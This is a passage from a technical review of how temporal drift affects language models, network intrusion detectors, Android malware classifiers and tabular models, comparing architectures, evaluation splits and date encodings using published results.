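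Ushio and Camacho-Collados tested ten pretrained models on tweets, including RoBERTa and versions with later training data. They measured how much each model improved when its labelled training set included tweets from the test period. If pretraining on later text protected a model against drift, that model should have improved less. In recognising names, the gain was 3.5% when the pretraining text covered the test period and 3.8% when it did not. In classifying topics, the gains were 2.0% and 0.6% respectively, the opposite of the expected pattern.

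That study also found that drift depends on the task. Training only on earlier tweets lowered hate speech detection scores by an average of 4.5 points but barely changed sentiment scores. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (Agarwal and Nenkova, 2021) similarly found that models with pretrained representations did not deteriorate on every task.

Look-ahead is a more serious problem when later text reveals the answer. *NoLBERT* (2025) gives the example of predicting stock returns from old news, where a model may have memorized what happened to the share price. In *DatedGPT* (2026), one model's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, rose from 3.20 to 3.65 when the researchers used its latest version for every year instead of versions trained only on earlier text. Later web pages are much less likely to reveal how many stars a particular customer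 gave a product.

*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) avoids look-ahead with ChronoBERT, a series of encoders each trained only on text available by a certain date. Repeating the review and abstract experiments with such a series would show how much of each model's stability comes from look-ahead. In the paper's test on financial news, the bias from look-ahead was modest.

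### Language models on later text

Next-word prediction needs no labels, so researchers can measure drift directly on new text. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained a 287-million-parameter Transformer on text up to September 2017 and tested it on text from 2018 and 2019. For comparison, they trained the same architecture on an equal amount of text that included the test years.

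They measured perplexity, which is lower for better models. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely words.

| Text | Perplexity with training text from the test years | Perplexity with older text only | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (WMT) | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6% |
| News (larger collection) | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 8% |

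The older model fell further behind over the two test years. The gap grew most for names and numbers, and it grew faster for text about politics and sport than for text about lifestyle. A larger model, with 448 million parameters, was more accurate overall, but it fell behind just as quickly when its training data was old. By late 2019, the smaller model trained on recent data did better than the larger model trained on older data.

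A result from Lazaridou and colleagues suggests how architecture could matter. They looked at words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a poisoning in 2018. The older model's perplexity was about 695 the first time such a word appeared in an article. The second time, it fell to 76 if the first mention was still within the model's memory, but was about 2,700 if it was not. Self-attention can copy a new name from earlier in an article even when the model's weights are out of date. A recurrent network has to keep the name in a state of fixed size, so copying it may be harder in a long article.

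Recent work confirms that language models still become less accurate on later text. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained separate 411-million-parameter models on single years of web text between 2013 and 2025. They compared each model's loss on a test year with that of a model trained on the test year itself:

excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Here s is the training year and t is the test year. The subtraction removes the effect of the test year's difficulty, which the arXiv comparison does not do. Excess loss grew steadily with the gap between s and t, and was larger when models were tested on years after the training year than on years before it. Thomas and colleagues did not compare architectures, though the same calculation would work for such a comparison.

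*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026), the closest recent comparison of architectures, tested 80 language models on text published in July 2026. Each score is the size to which a model's predictions could compress the text, as a percentage of the original size, so lower is better. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the recurrent RWKV-7 scored 6.71%, the Transformer Qwen3 scored 6.80%, and Falcon-H1, which combines attention with state-space layers, scored 6.95%.

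These scores do not show which architecture drifts least. The models had different training data, and Tan and colleagues tested them on a single month, so the scores do not show how performance changes as the test text gets further in time from the training data. Olmo-Hybrid-7B and OLMo-3-7B come from one developer and may be somewhat better matched. The hybrid, which replaces some attention layers with recurrent ones, scored 7.39%, and OLMo-3-7B, a Transformer, scored 7.54%. But without scores on older text, it is impossible to tell whether the hybrid ages more slowly or is just a better model.

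The study provides some support for the idea that attention helps more in long documents. On scientific papers, RWKV-7 compressed text near the beginning better than Qwen3 by 0.07 percentage points, but between 16 and 32 kilobytes into a document it was worse by 0.37 points. These figures cover all words, so they do not show whether the difference comes from new names and terms.

No published study appears to have trained recurrent, state-space and Transformer language models on the same dated text and compared them on text from a series of later periods. Such a study would need to match the models' initial loss as well as their training data. It could also score the first and later mentions of new words separately, to distinguish outdated knowledge from the ability to learn new words within a document.

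## Network attacks and malware: sequence models against models of single records

Every trained network in the text experiments received the same word vectors, but models that detect network attacks often differ in how much data they receive as well as in how they process it. In *Evaluating Lightweight Transformers for Network Intrusion Detection under Temporal Drift*, Jardim Neto and Marcondes (2026) found that a small Transformer detected attacks better over time than three other models. But two of those three models classified each record on its own, while the Transformer also received the 15 records before it.

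Each record describes a flow, which is one exchange between two computers, using features such as its duration and the number of packets sent. The data come from MAWIFlow, a benchmark that Schraven, Windmann and Niggemann (2026) introduced in *MAWIFlow benchmark*. It is based on recordings of a link between Japan and the United States. Jardim Neto and Marcondes used 74 days of traffic from 2007 to 2024, with about 9.9 million flows and 89 features per flow.

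### The models and the score

The study compared four models:

- XGBoost builds a series of decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It receives one flow at a time.
- The MLP also receives one flow at a time.
- The CNN-BiLSTM applies convolutional filters to 16 consecutive flows, then passes the result to an LSTM that reads in both directions.
- The Transformer also receives 16 consecutive flows. It has two layers and about 416,000 parameters, and its attention is causal, so each flow can draw only on itself and earlier flows.

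The last two models use the 16 flows to classify only the final one. In the main experiment, the researchers trained each model on data from 2007 up to a cutoff year, tested it on every later year, and repeated this for each cutoff.

They scored the models by F1 on the attack class. This combines precision, the share of flagged flows that are attacks, with recall, the share of attacks that the model flags. To summarise how F1 changes with the temporal gap, they used the normalized area under time, or nAUT:

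nAUT over H years = (1/H) × sum of [F(t) + F(t + 1)]/2 for t = 0 to H − 1

Here F(t) is the median F1 over all cutoffs at a gap of t years, and F(0) comes from held-out flows in the training window. The formula gives the average of F(t) over gaps from 0 to H years.

For example, suppose a model has an F1 of 0.80 at a gap of zero, then 0.60, 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35 at gaps of one to five years. Its nAUT over one year is (0.80 + 0.60)/2 = 0.70. The averages for the five yearly steps are 0.70, 0.55, 0.475, 0.425 and 0.375, so its nAUT over five years is their mean, 0.505.

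The results were as follows:

| Model | Flows per input | nAUT over one year | Over three years | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16 | 0.568 | 0.474 | 0.386 |
| CNN-BiLSTM | 16 | 0.439 | 0.358 | 0.289 |
| XGBoost | 1 | 0.377 | 0.325 | 0.285 |
| MLP | 1 | 0.282 | 0.210 | 0.165 |

The ranking over one year was the same for all five random seeds. A Friedman test, which checks whether models' ranks agree across runs more than expected by chance, gave p = 0.002. No two models differed significantly after correction for the six pairwise comparisons, but five seeds were too few to show such a difference. Even when one model wins all five times, the lowest possible p-value in the paired test is 1/32, or 0.031, and seven seeds would have been enough to get below the corrected threshold of 0.0083.

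More seeds would still not show whether the ranking holds on another network link.

### Present performance and decay

A model can have a high nAUT and still decay quickly. The example model above fell from 0.80 to 0.60 in its first year, but a model that stayed at 0.70 would have the same one-year nAUT. Jardim Neto and Marcondes acknowledge that the score does not separate present from future performance. The Transformer's lead could therefore come partly or even mainly from better performance at a gap of zero.

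The published scores allow a rough check on decay. The three horizons overlap, so subtracting one area from another and dividing by the number of years between them gives the average F1 for that period. For example, the average between years three and five is (5 × five-year nAUT − 3 × three-year nAUT)/2. The figures below are new calculations from the published scores.

| Model | Average F1, years 0–1 | Years 1–3 | Years 3–5 | Five-year nAUT as a share of one-year nAUT |
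|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.568 | 0.427 | 0.254 | 68% |
| CNN-BiLSTM | 0.439 | 0.318 | 0.186 | 66% |
| XGBoost | 0.377 | 0.299 | 0.225 | 76% |
| MLP | 0.282 | 0.174 | 0.098 | 59% |

XGBoost kept the largest share of its early score. Its F1 was 0.191 below the Transformer's in the first year but 0.029 below between years three and five, when XGBoost also beat the CNN-BiLSTM. That later gap is small compared with the variation between the Transformer's seeds, whose one-year scores ranged from 0.498 to 0.639. The Transformer would therefore be a good choice for someone who retrains every year, but its advantage over XGBoost is much less certain after several years without retraining.

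The scores at a gap of zero may also include some drift. The researchers split each training window by time, using the first 60% of the data for fitting, the next 20% for choosing when to stop training and the last 20% for testing. They do not make clear whether they split each year separately or the whole window at once. If they split the whole window, a model with ten years of data would have learned from only about the first six, and its score at a gap of zero would include several years of drift. This would affect all four models, but it would make these scores a poor measure of in-distribution performance.

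### Sixteen flows or one

The Transformer and the CNN-BiLSTM may have done well because they received more information. An attacker who scans a network for weaknesses can produce many similar flows in quick succession, and 16 in a row look suspicious even if each would look harmless alone. An MLP or XGBoost could use the same evidence if it received all 16 flows as one list of 1,424 numbers.

The extra flows could also help a model cope with drift. If ordinary flows become larger over the years, a model that receives one flow may mistake a normal flow for an unusually large one, whereas a model that receives 16 can compare it with other current traffic. As in forecasting, any architecture with the same input could benefit.

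Training the Transformer on windows of one flow could have separated the effect of the input from that of the architecture. The researchers left this test for future work, along with windows of 4, 8 and 32 flows, so they do not claim that sequential context caused the difference.

Comparing models with the same input avoids this problem. The Transformer scored 0.129 higher than the CNN-BiLSTM over one year, but the two kept almost the same share of their scores over five years. So the Transformer was better at the task but did not clearly decay more slowly. Tuning may explain part of the difference in scores. Both models had five tuning trials, but the Transformer's layout was already fixed based on earlier research, whereas the CNN-BiLSTM's trials were also used to choose layer sizes.

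The difference in decay was larger between the two single-flow models. XGBoost kept 76% of its score and the MLP kept 59%, but XGBoost had 50 tuning trials and the MLP had five.

*Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?* (Moczkodan and Ragab, 2026) illustrates how much the input can matter. It compared nine models on CIC-IDS2017, which contains five days of simulated attacks and ordinary traffic. Some models received up to 20 flows from the same conversation, and others received only the last flow. On a random split, an LSTM reached a macro-F1 of 0.776, a Transformer 0.775 and a random forest 0.769, although the random forest received only one flow and trained on about a fifth as many examples. The MLP, also given one flow, did much worse.

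About 73% of the windows contained fewer than 20 real flows. Moczkodan and Ragab first filled the empty places by repeating the last flow, as earlier studies had done, which gives the model an artificial cue about the length of the conversation. When they filled the places with zeros and masked them instead, the Transformer's score dropped markedly, while those of the LSTM, GRU and one-dimensional CNN stayed stable. On windows with 20 real flows, however, the Transformer scored highest, at 0.89.

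On MAWIFlow, padding affects only the first 15 flows of each data split, so it does not explain the Transformer's lead. But the comparison on CIC-IDS2017 shows that building the input differently can change the ranking of architectures. In a more extreme case, Moczkodan and Ragab found that a published hybrid of a CNN, an LSTM and a Transformer, with a reported accuracy of 99.20%, turned each flow into a sequence of length one. Its recurrent and attention layers therefore had no earlier flows to use.

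### F1 and the share of attacks

As in the earlier flu example, label shift can change F1 even if a detector works as well as before. A detector that catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of ordinary flows has an F1 of 0.84 when half the flows are attacks, 0.25 when 2.1% are, and 0.88 when 86.3% are.

The share of anomalous flows in Jardim Neto and Marcondes' sample ranged from 2.1% in 2017 to 86.3% in 2023. Their F1 scores therefore depend on which test years fall at each gap as well as on how well the models recognise attacks. Taking the median over cutoffs reduces the influence of extreme years but does not eliminate it.

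A detector that flags every flow would be a useful baseline. If a share p of the flows is anomalous, its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). Its F1 would exceed the Transformer's five-year nAUT of 0.386 in any year when more than about 24% of flows are anomalous, and the MLP's five-year score when more than 9% are. Without this baseline, it is hard to tell how useful the models still are after several years.

In the study's static test, the models also scored close to the same baseline, which flags every flow as an attack. The test used CICIoT2023, a dataset of traffic from 105 internet-connected devices, which the researchers split at random. All four models had an attack-class F1 above 0.98, and the Transformer and the CNN-BiLSTM both scored 0.989. But 97.7% of those flows are attacks, so flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.988.

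Macro-F1, which gives attacks and ordinary traffic equal weight, separates the models better. XGBoost scored 0.928, the MLP 0.864, the Transformer 0.841 and the CNN-BiLSTM 0.840. The flows in this dataset have no timestamps, so those in each window of 16 were in random order and formed no useful sequence. XGBoost led here but came third on MAWIFlow. This is consistent with context having helped the other models on MAWIFlow, but the two datasets differ in many other ways.

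### Other results on the same traffic

Jardim Neto and Marcondes also report that the ranking on MAWIFlow changed when they trained the models on windows of only one, two or three years. They limit their conclusions to models trained on all previous years. In their own experiments, Schraven and colleagues found that windows of two to three years best balanced initial accuracy and long-term robustness, so the Transformer may not keep its lead under the training schedule that works best.

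Two of the models also rank in the opposite order in the original benchmark. When trained on all previous years, XGBoost had a one-year nAUT of 0.752 and the CNN-BiLSTM had 0.732. These scores are much higher than the later study's, mainly because Schraven and colleagues balanced the classes in their sample. They also retuned the models for each training window, whereas Jardim Neto and Marcondes chose all settings once, on data from 2007. The original benchmark did not include a Transformer.

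The difference of 0.020 comes from single runs and could be due to chance. Tuning and class balance are also plausible reasons for the reversal. The neural networks in the later study weighted the two classes according to their frequency in the training data. XGBoost's class weight was tuned, at least in the static test. If the researchers also fixed it in 2007 for the MAWIFlow test, it may have been a poor fit for later training windows, since the share of attacks changed so much.

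An earlier version of the benchmark gives stronger evidence that a neural network can hold up better than decision trees. *MAWIFlow Benchmark* (Schraven, Windmann and Niggemann, 2025) tested models on traffic from January 2021 after training them on traffic from either the same month or January 2011. A random forest's AUC, which does not depend on the share of attacks, was 0.90 with current training data and 0.61 with the older data, while a CNN-BiLSTM's was 0.89 and 0.79. The CNN-BiLSTM kept 74% of its advantage over chance (an AUC of 0.5), compared with 28% for the random forest.

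This comparison has two strengths. The test month is the same throughout, so a change in its difficulty cannot explain the loss, and the two models started out almost equally accurate. The input-window problem may not arise either, because the paper describes no windows of consecutive flows and the network seems to have applied its filters and recurrent layers to the features within a single flow. If so, its robustness did not come from information about earlier flows.

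However, the result covers only a few months and one network design. The random forest did even worse, at 0.55, when trained on data from January 2016, so its performance did not simply decline as the temporal gap grew. The comparison also lacks an MLP, so it is unclear whether convolution and recurrence helped or any neural network would have done as well.

The labels add uncertainty to all the MAWIFlow results. They combine the output of four automatic detectors, because nobody knows for certain which flows on the link were attacks. If changes in traffic made those detectors behave differently, a model's F1 could fall even if it still recognised real attacks. Schraven and colleagues list changes in annotation quality among the long-term problems for such systems.

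### Android malware with the same input for every model

In one comparison of malware detectors, all the models receive the same information. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) introduced *LAMDA*, a dataset of just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. *LAMDA* describes each app with 4,561 yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests access to the user's location. The researchers trained four models on apps from 2013 and 2014, then tested them on held-out apps from those years and on later apps.

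Two of the models, LightGBM and XGBoost, are boosted decision trees. The linear support vector machine (SVM) adds up a weight for each feature and compares the total with a threshold.

| Model | F1, 2013–2014 | F1, 2016–2017 | F1, 2018–2025 | AUC, 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 97.5% | 59.5% | 47.2% | 78.0% |
| MLP | 97.2% | 56.6% | 47.6% | 84.0% |
| XGBoost | 97.1% | 55.8% | 42.8% | 76.9% |
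| Linear SVM | 95.0% | 52.9% | 41.9% | 79.1% |

The order by F1 barely changed. The MLP moved ahead of LightGBM in 2018–2025, but by only 0.4 points, while the scores had standard deviations of more than 25 points across years and runs. The two tree methods differed from each other by 4.5 points, so the choice between two implementations of the same idea mattered more than the choice between LightGBM and a neural network. (Tree ensembles and networks also compete closely on business data, as the next section shows.)

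LightGBM and the MLP both had an AUC of about 99.5% on apps from the training years, but the MLP was six points ahead in 2018–2025. Its better ranking of apps hardly helped its F1 at a fixed threshold. The two measures can disagree because F1 depends on the threshold at which a model raises an alarm. LightGBM missed only 1.7% of malware in the training years but 64.1% in 2018–2025, while its false alarm rate stayed below 3%. Later malware often scored below the old threshold, even when the model still ranked it above harmless apps.

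The MLP's advantage in AUC did not carry over to a second collection of Android apps, API Graph. Haque and colleagues trained the models on apps from 2012 and tested them on apps from 2013 to 2018. The MLP and LightGBM had nearly equal F1 scores in 2013, at 85.8% and 86.0%. In 2015–2018, the F1 score was 68.2% for LightGBM, 66.2% for the linear SVM and 63.9% for the MLP. LightGBM also had the highest AUC in those years, at 95.7%, compared with 87.1% for the MLP. Across the two datasets, neither MLPs nor decision trees were consistently more robust to drift.

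Performance on LAMDA also fluctuated over time, with F1 falling sharply from 2016 to 2017, recovering in 2019–2022, and falling again from 2023 to 2024. The dataset was meant to contain equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, but not enough malware could be found for 2017 or for 2023–2025. Some of the dips in F1 may therefore reflect the smaller share of malware, although the large increase in missed malware shows that the models also became worse at detecting it.

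Retraining can reduce these losses for several kinds of model. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) tested an MLP, a random forest, an SVM and XGBoost on 20 combinations of malware families. Models retrained whenever a detector found drift were much more accurate than models left unchanged, and only slightly less accurate than models retrained at regular intervals.

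### CNNs, LSTMs and Transformers on malware

*Demystifying Feature Engineering in Malware Analysis of API Call Sequences* (Qu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared a CNN, an LSTM and a Transformer at identifying the type of malware from the same sequences of API calls. These calls are the requests a Windows program makes to the operating system to open files, use memory and so on. The researchers recorded the first 1,024 calls of each program. They trained the models on programs from before May 2019, tested them on later ones, and chose the settings on a separate validation period.

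The researchers also prepared the calls in two ways. One used expert knowledge to encode names, text, numbers and memory addresses separately. The other treated the whole record as a sequence of words. The table shows macro-F1 on the later programs, after the researchers added more examples of a rare malware type.

| Architecture | Expert encoding | Word sequence |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 99.1% | 89.7% |
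| LSTM | 98.2% | 87.4% |
| Transformer | 97.0% | 85.8% |

The CNN did best and the Transformer worst with both encodings, the reverse of the order on MAWIFlow. Qu and colleagues suggest that short local patterns of calls identify malware well, which suits convolution. The encoding affected F1 more than the architecture did. Switching from words to the expert encoding raised F1 by 9 to 11 points, whereas the best and worst architectures differed by 2 to 4 points with the same encoding.

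These scores measure future performance at a single cutoff. The study gives no matching scores for held-out programs from the training period, so the results do not show which architecture decayed least. The drift was also fairly mild in some respects, because the researchers kept the proportions of malware families constant from month to month and found little change in the mix of feature types. The test data did include two new malware families, but only 160 examples of them in total.

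*AsmRAG* (2026) reports scores at several points in time, but each model uses different inputs. The test programs date from June 2023 to December 2024 and are divided into four periods. From the first period to the last, F1 fell from 0.948 to 0.905 for a classifier using EMBER, a standard set of file features. It fell from 0.932 to 0.898 for ResNeXt+, a convolutional network that processes each program as an image. The convolutional network's F1 fell by 0.9 points less but was still slightly lower in the last period.

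The score of the study's own system, which uses a language model and retrieves known programs with similar code, fell only from 0.968 to 0.951. It had the highest score in every period and the smallest decline, so a system that performs well at first does not always decay faster. The system differs from the other two in its input, its access to stored examples, and its architecture, and any of these could explain its stability.

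## Business tables: when the training procedure looks like an architecture effect

Companies store many of their records as tables, with a row for each order, loan or insurance quote and a column for each feature. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) tested neural networks and decision trees on eight such tables. Networks that look up similar past rows did poorly on later data.

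Cai and Ye then showed in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* that part of this apparent weakness came from the training procedure. ModernNCA, one of the look-up networks, ranked much higher when it could train on the most recent records, which the original procedure had set aside to choose between versions of a model. Boosted decision trees stayed near the top under both procedures.

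### Eight tables split by date

Rubachev and colleagues first examined 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks. Among those without other problems, 53 could have drifted over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to split them by date.

They therefore assembled eight dated datasets. Four came from Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, and cover house prices, insurance quotes, shopping offers and loan defaults. The other four came from a large technology company and cover restaurant cooking times, grocery deliveries, driving times and temperatures. The datasets have between 98 and 1,026 features each. The researchers trained each model on the oldest rows, chose its settings on later ones and tested it on the newest, using 15 random seeds.

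The main designs were:

- The MLP receives the features of a row as one list of numbers.
- MLP-PLR is an MLP that first expands each number into several learned sine and cosine values, which makes it easier for the network to react to small differences.
- FT-Transformer turns each feature into a vector and applies self-attention across the features.
- TabR and ModernNCA are retrieval-based models. They find the training rows most similar to a new row and use their labels. If the three most similar flats sold for 100, 110 and 150 thousand, and the model gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it predicts 113 thousand.
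- XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are boosted decision trees.

The table shows each model's average rank among 18 methods, where lower is better, and its error on two of the datasets.

| Model | Average rank | Error, cooking times | Error, house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 2.9 | 0.4823 | 0.2419 |
| LightGBM | 3.1 | 0.4826 | 0.2468 |
| CatBoost | 3.4 | 0.4823 | 0.2482 |
| MLP-PLR | 3.8 | 0.4812 | 0.2438 |
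| FT-Transformer | 4.8 | 0.4820 | 0.2440 |
| MLP | 5.0 | 0.4820 | 0.2508 |
| ModernNCA | 5.6 | 0.4825 | 0.2593 |
| TabR | 6.0 | 0.4828 | 0.2820 |

Ranks don't measure how large the differences are. The highest error in the table is 0.3% above the lowest on cooking times and 17% above it on house prices. An ensemble of MLP-PLR networks had the best average rank, 2.4, so boosted trees were not clearly ahead of every neural approach.

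These scores measure how well the models perform on future data, not how much their performance decays. To see how drift affected the comparison, Rubachev and colleagues also tested four of the models on random splits of the same size. In six of the eight datasets, XGBoost's lead over the MLPs was smaller on later data than on random test rows.

This might mean that boosted trees are less robust to drift, or that they had an unfair advantage on the random splits, as the decision trees that predicted the icebreaker's fuel use did.

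Retrieval had worked well on earlier benchmarks but did not work well here. Rubachev and colleagues suggest two reasons, though they did not test either directly. First, retrieval relies on old rows being a good guide to new ones, but a flat sold three years ago may match a new listing in every feature and still have sold at a price that is now out of date. Second, these tables have many noisy or overlapping features, which make it harder to find rows that are truly similar.

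### Training lag and validation bias

Cai and Ye instead studied the training procedure, keeping the test period fixed and changing only how they split the earlier rows between training and validation.

A neural network learns in repeated passes through its training rows. After each pass, researchers score it on the validation rows, and they keep the version with the best score. They also use validation scores to choose settings such as the number of layers. The network never trains on the validation rows. In TabReD, these were the newest rows before the test period, so the models trained only on older rows.

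This causes two problems. The first is training lag, the time between the training rows and the test rows. The second is validation bias, which arises when the validation rows are closer in time to the training rows than the test rows are. The version that does best after a short gap may not do best after a long one.

Cai and Ye separated the two effects with four splits. In a simplified version, the older data form four equal blocks in order of time, and block 5 is the test period:

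| Split | Training block | Validation block | Test block |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| (b) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| (c) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| (d) | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Splits (a) and (b) have the same validation rows, but the training rows in (b) are closer in time to the test rows. Moving from (a) to (b) improved the scores of three models, MLP-PLR, ModernNCA and TabM (an efficient ensemble of MLPs), by an average of 1.62%. ModernNCA gained the most, at 2.19%, which fits the idea that retrieval works less well when the retrieved rows are old.

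Splits (a) and (c) use the same training rows, but in (c) the validation rows come right after them, long before the test rows. Using (a) instead of (c) improved scores by 0.59% on average, and TabM gained the most, at 0.83%.

Split (d) takes its validation rows from before the training period instead of after it. It did 0.91% worse than (b), a smaller loss than the 1.62% gain from reducing the lag. Cai and Ye concluded that it is better to validate on older rows and keep the newest for training.

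The evidence that retrieval is especially sensitive to training lag comes from one dataset, house prices, according to a new calculation from the published scores. Moving from (a) to (b) cut ModernNCA's error on that dataset by 14%, which accounts for about four fifths of its average gain. The dataset is also the smallest of the eight, with about 28,000 rows, and among the most unevenly spread over time. On the other seven datasets, all three models improved by an average of 0.4% to 0.5%, though all three did slightly worse on the temperature data with the shorter lag.

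### How the ranking changed

Cai and Ye's revised split uses the newest pre-test rows for training and older ones for validation. They compared it with the original TabReD split and with a random split of the same pre-test rows. Unlike a random test set, this random split does not hide drift, because the test rows still come from a later period.

The table gives average ranks among 11 methods. The last column adds information about the date, which the next part of this section explains.

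| Model | Original split | Random split | Revised split | Revised split with date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 4.25 | 3.13 | 2.13 | 2.88 |
| XGBoost | 3.38 | 3.13 | 3.38 | 4.50 |
| TabM | 3.13 | 2.75 | 4.00 | 3.13 |
| LightGBM | 4.75 | 4.88 | 4.38 | 5.00 |
| ModernNCA | 6.50 | 4.75 | 4.88 | 4.63 |
| MLP-PLR | 4.38 | 5.63 | 5.75 | 6.63 |
| FT-Transformer | 6.88 | 5.63 | 7.50 | 6.25 |
| MLP | 7.75 | 8.25 | 8.00 | 7.88 |
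| TabR | 7.38 | 8.00 | 8.13 | 6.25 |

MLP-PLR ranked about two places ahead of ModernNCA with the original split, but about one place behind it with either of the other splits. The test rows were the same throughout, so the original gap is weak evidence of how well the two architectures handle drift, although it seemed to show that retrieval copes badly with it.

The result for FT-Transformer is less clear. It improved from 6.88 to 5.63 with the random split but worsened to 7.50 with the revised one, although both splits let the model train on recent rows.

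TabR's rank did not improve with either split. Its scores improved by 2.2% with the revised split, but most other models improved by a similar amount or more. Limited tuning may partly explain its low rank, since Cai and Ye ran 100 tuning trials for most methods but only 25 for TabR and FT-Transformer, which are slow to train on large tables. Retrieval in general is unlikely to explain it, because ModernNCA also uses retrieval and recovered.

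Averaged over all 11 methods, scores rose by 2.17% with the random split and 2.18% with the revised one. But the random split was much less reliable. It increased the standard deviation of the scores by an average of 154%, compared with 17% for the revised split, partly because the result depends on which rows are randomly chosen for training.

The gains also varied widely between datasets. About 95% of ModernNCA's gain with the revised split came from shopping offers and house prices, and its average gain on the other six datasets was below 0.2%. The plain MLP gained 3.5% on average, but more than half of that came from loan defaults, where its AUC rose from 0.47 to 0.55, which is still barely better than chance.

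In the original study, an MLP reached an AUC of 0.85 on the same loan data. Cai and Ye had removed special encodings of numerical features to compare models more fairly, and they say that simple networks perform poorly on this dataset without them. Input preparation therefore affected the MLP far more than the choice of split did.

Boosted trees gained about as much from the revised split as ModernNCA did. XGBoost's scores rose by 2.1% and CatBoost's by 2.4%, compared with 2.5% for ModernNCA. XGBoost beat ModernNCA on seven of the eight datasets with the original split, and with the revised split it still won on six and tied on one. So although the rule for choosing a model had made ModernNCA look weaker than MLP-PLR, it does not explain why ModernNCA did worse than XGBoost.

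The effect of the split may not carry over to other benchmarks. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models on 142 tables, some of which call for a split by date or by group (such as hospital or customer). On those tables, splitting the older rows at random for validation gave worse scores on average than splitting them by date or group, but the overall ranking of models was the same.

This contradicts Cai and Ye less than it may seem to. *Beyond IID* used cross-validation, in which each block of rows serves once for validation and otherwise for training. Most of the resulting models therefore learned from the newest rows however the blocks were drawn, so there was little training lag to remove.

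### Giving the model the date

Cai and Ye also examined which changes in the data a network's internal features reflect. The rows of the insurance table varied in weekly and yearly cycles and showed a long-term trend, but the features of a trained MLP reflected only the difference between weekdays and weekends.

They therefore added the date as an extra input, in a form that makes cycles easy to learn. For a cycle of length T, a row with date t receives the values

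sin(2πkt/T) and cos(2πkt/T), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

With a weekly cycle and k = 1, these values are 0 and 1 on day 0 and again on day 7, so the network receives the same signal on the same weekday. Halfway through the week they are 0 and −1. Larger values of k describe quicker changes within the week. A network can combine these waves, as in a Fourier series, to approximate any smooth weekly pattern. Cai and Ye used yearly, monthly, weekly and daily cycles, and optionally added the date as a plain number to capture a trend.

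The scores of the eight neural methods rose by a further 0.74% on average. The plain MLP gained 1.31%, but about three quarters of that came from house prices. MLP-PLR and TabM gained less than 0.1%. In tests on three models, simpler ways of adding the date lowered scores: entering it as one number lowered them by 0.05%, and splitting it into year, month, day, hour, minute and second lowered them by 0.39%.

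TabR's rank improved from 8.13 to 6.25 when it was given the date, plausibly because it could then retrieve more rows from a similar time of the week or year. The experiment does not show which rows it retrieved, however. Only the neural networks received the date in this form, so the last column of the table does not compare them fairly with boosted trees.

In a later paper, *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (Cai and Ye, 2025), the same researchers used the date to adjust the other features. A salary of 50,000 may be high in one year and ordinary ten years later. Their method learns a scale, a shift and a change of shape for each feature as functions of the date, so the network can receive similar values for a high salary in both years.

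This raised the plain MLP's scores by 2.09%, and about two thirds of the gain again came from house prices. TabM with rescaled inputs had the best average rank of all the methods, at 3.5, ahead of CatBoost at 4.4. It beat CatBoost on five datasets, tied on one and lost on two, mostly by small margins. CatBoost was run without the rescaling, so the result is stronger evidence for the value of handling the date well than for an advantage of neural networks over trees.

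### A Transformer that learns to expect drift

The methods so far build assumptions about time into a model's inputs. Another approach is to train a general-purpose network on examples of drift until it learns to account for drift. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) does this with TabPFN, a Transformer for tables.

Unlike the other networks in this section, TabPFN receives a whole table of labelled rows together with the new rows and predicts the missing labels in one step. Its weights do not change when it receives a new table. McCarter (2025) points out in *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* that "fitting" TabPFN simply means storing the training data.

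The network learns how to make such predictions beforehand, from millions of artificial tables. A computer program creates each one by drawing a random set of causal rules and using them to generate rows. The network sees some of the labels and learns to predict the rest. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes the result as an approximation to the following average:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

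Here D is the labelled table, x is a new row, y is its label, and θ is one possible set of rules behind the data. Each set of rules makes a prediction, which is weighted by how probable those rules are given the table. For example, suppose only two sets of rules are possible. One gives a borrower a 90% chance of default and the other 20%. If the first set has a probability of 75% given the table, the combined prediction is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 20% = 72.5%.

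The patterns TabPFN favours therefore depend on the artificial tables used to train it as well as its architecture. Changing the tables can change the model's assumptions while the architecture stays the same. TabICL, a similar model, is trained partly on artificial tables whose rules come from fitted XGBoost models, so a Transformer can learn some of the assumptions of decision trees.

Ordinary TabPFN learned from tables whose rules stay the same. Helli and colleagues trained a version on tables in which some of the rules change over time. In one table, the effect of income on default might be 2 in the first period, 1.5 in the second and 1 in the third. A second random set of rules controls these changes, so several effects can shift together, linearly or nonlinearly. After training on enough such tables, the network learns to look for a trend in the labelled rows and continue it into later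 periods.

The researchers trained both this version and an ordinary TabPFN on about 30.7 million artificial tables each, then compared them with boosted trees and other neural networks on 18 small datasets, eight synthetic and ten real. The table shows performance on later periods.

| Test data | Measure | Drift-Resilient TabPFN | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Accuracy | 75.4% | 66.5% |
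| Synthetic | AUC | 0.844 | 0.749 |
| Real | Accuracy | 73.6% | 71.2% |
| Real | AUC | 0.822 | 0.820 |

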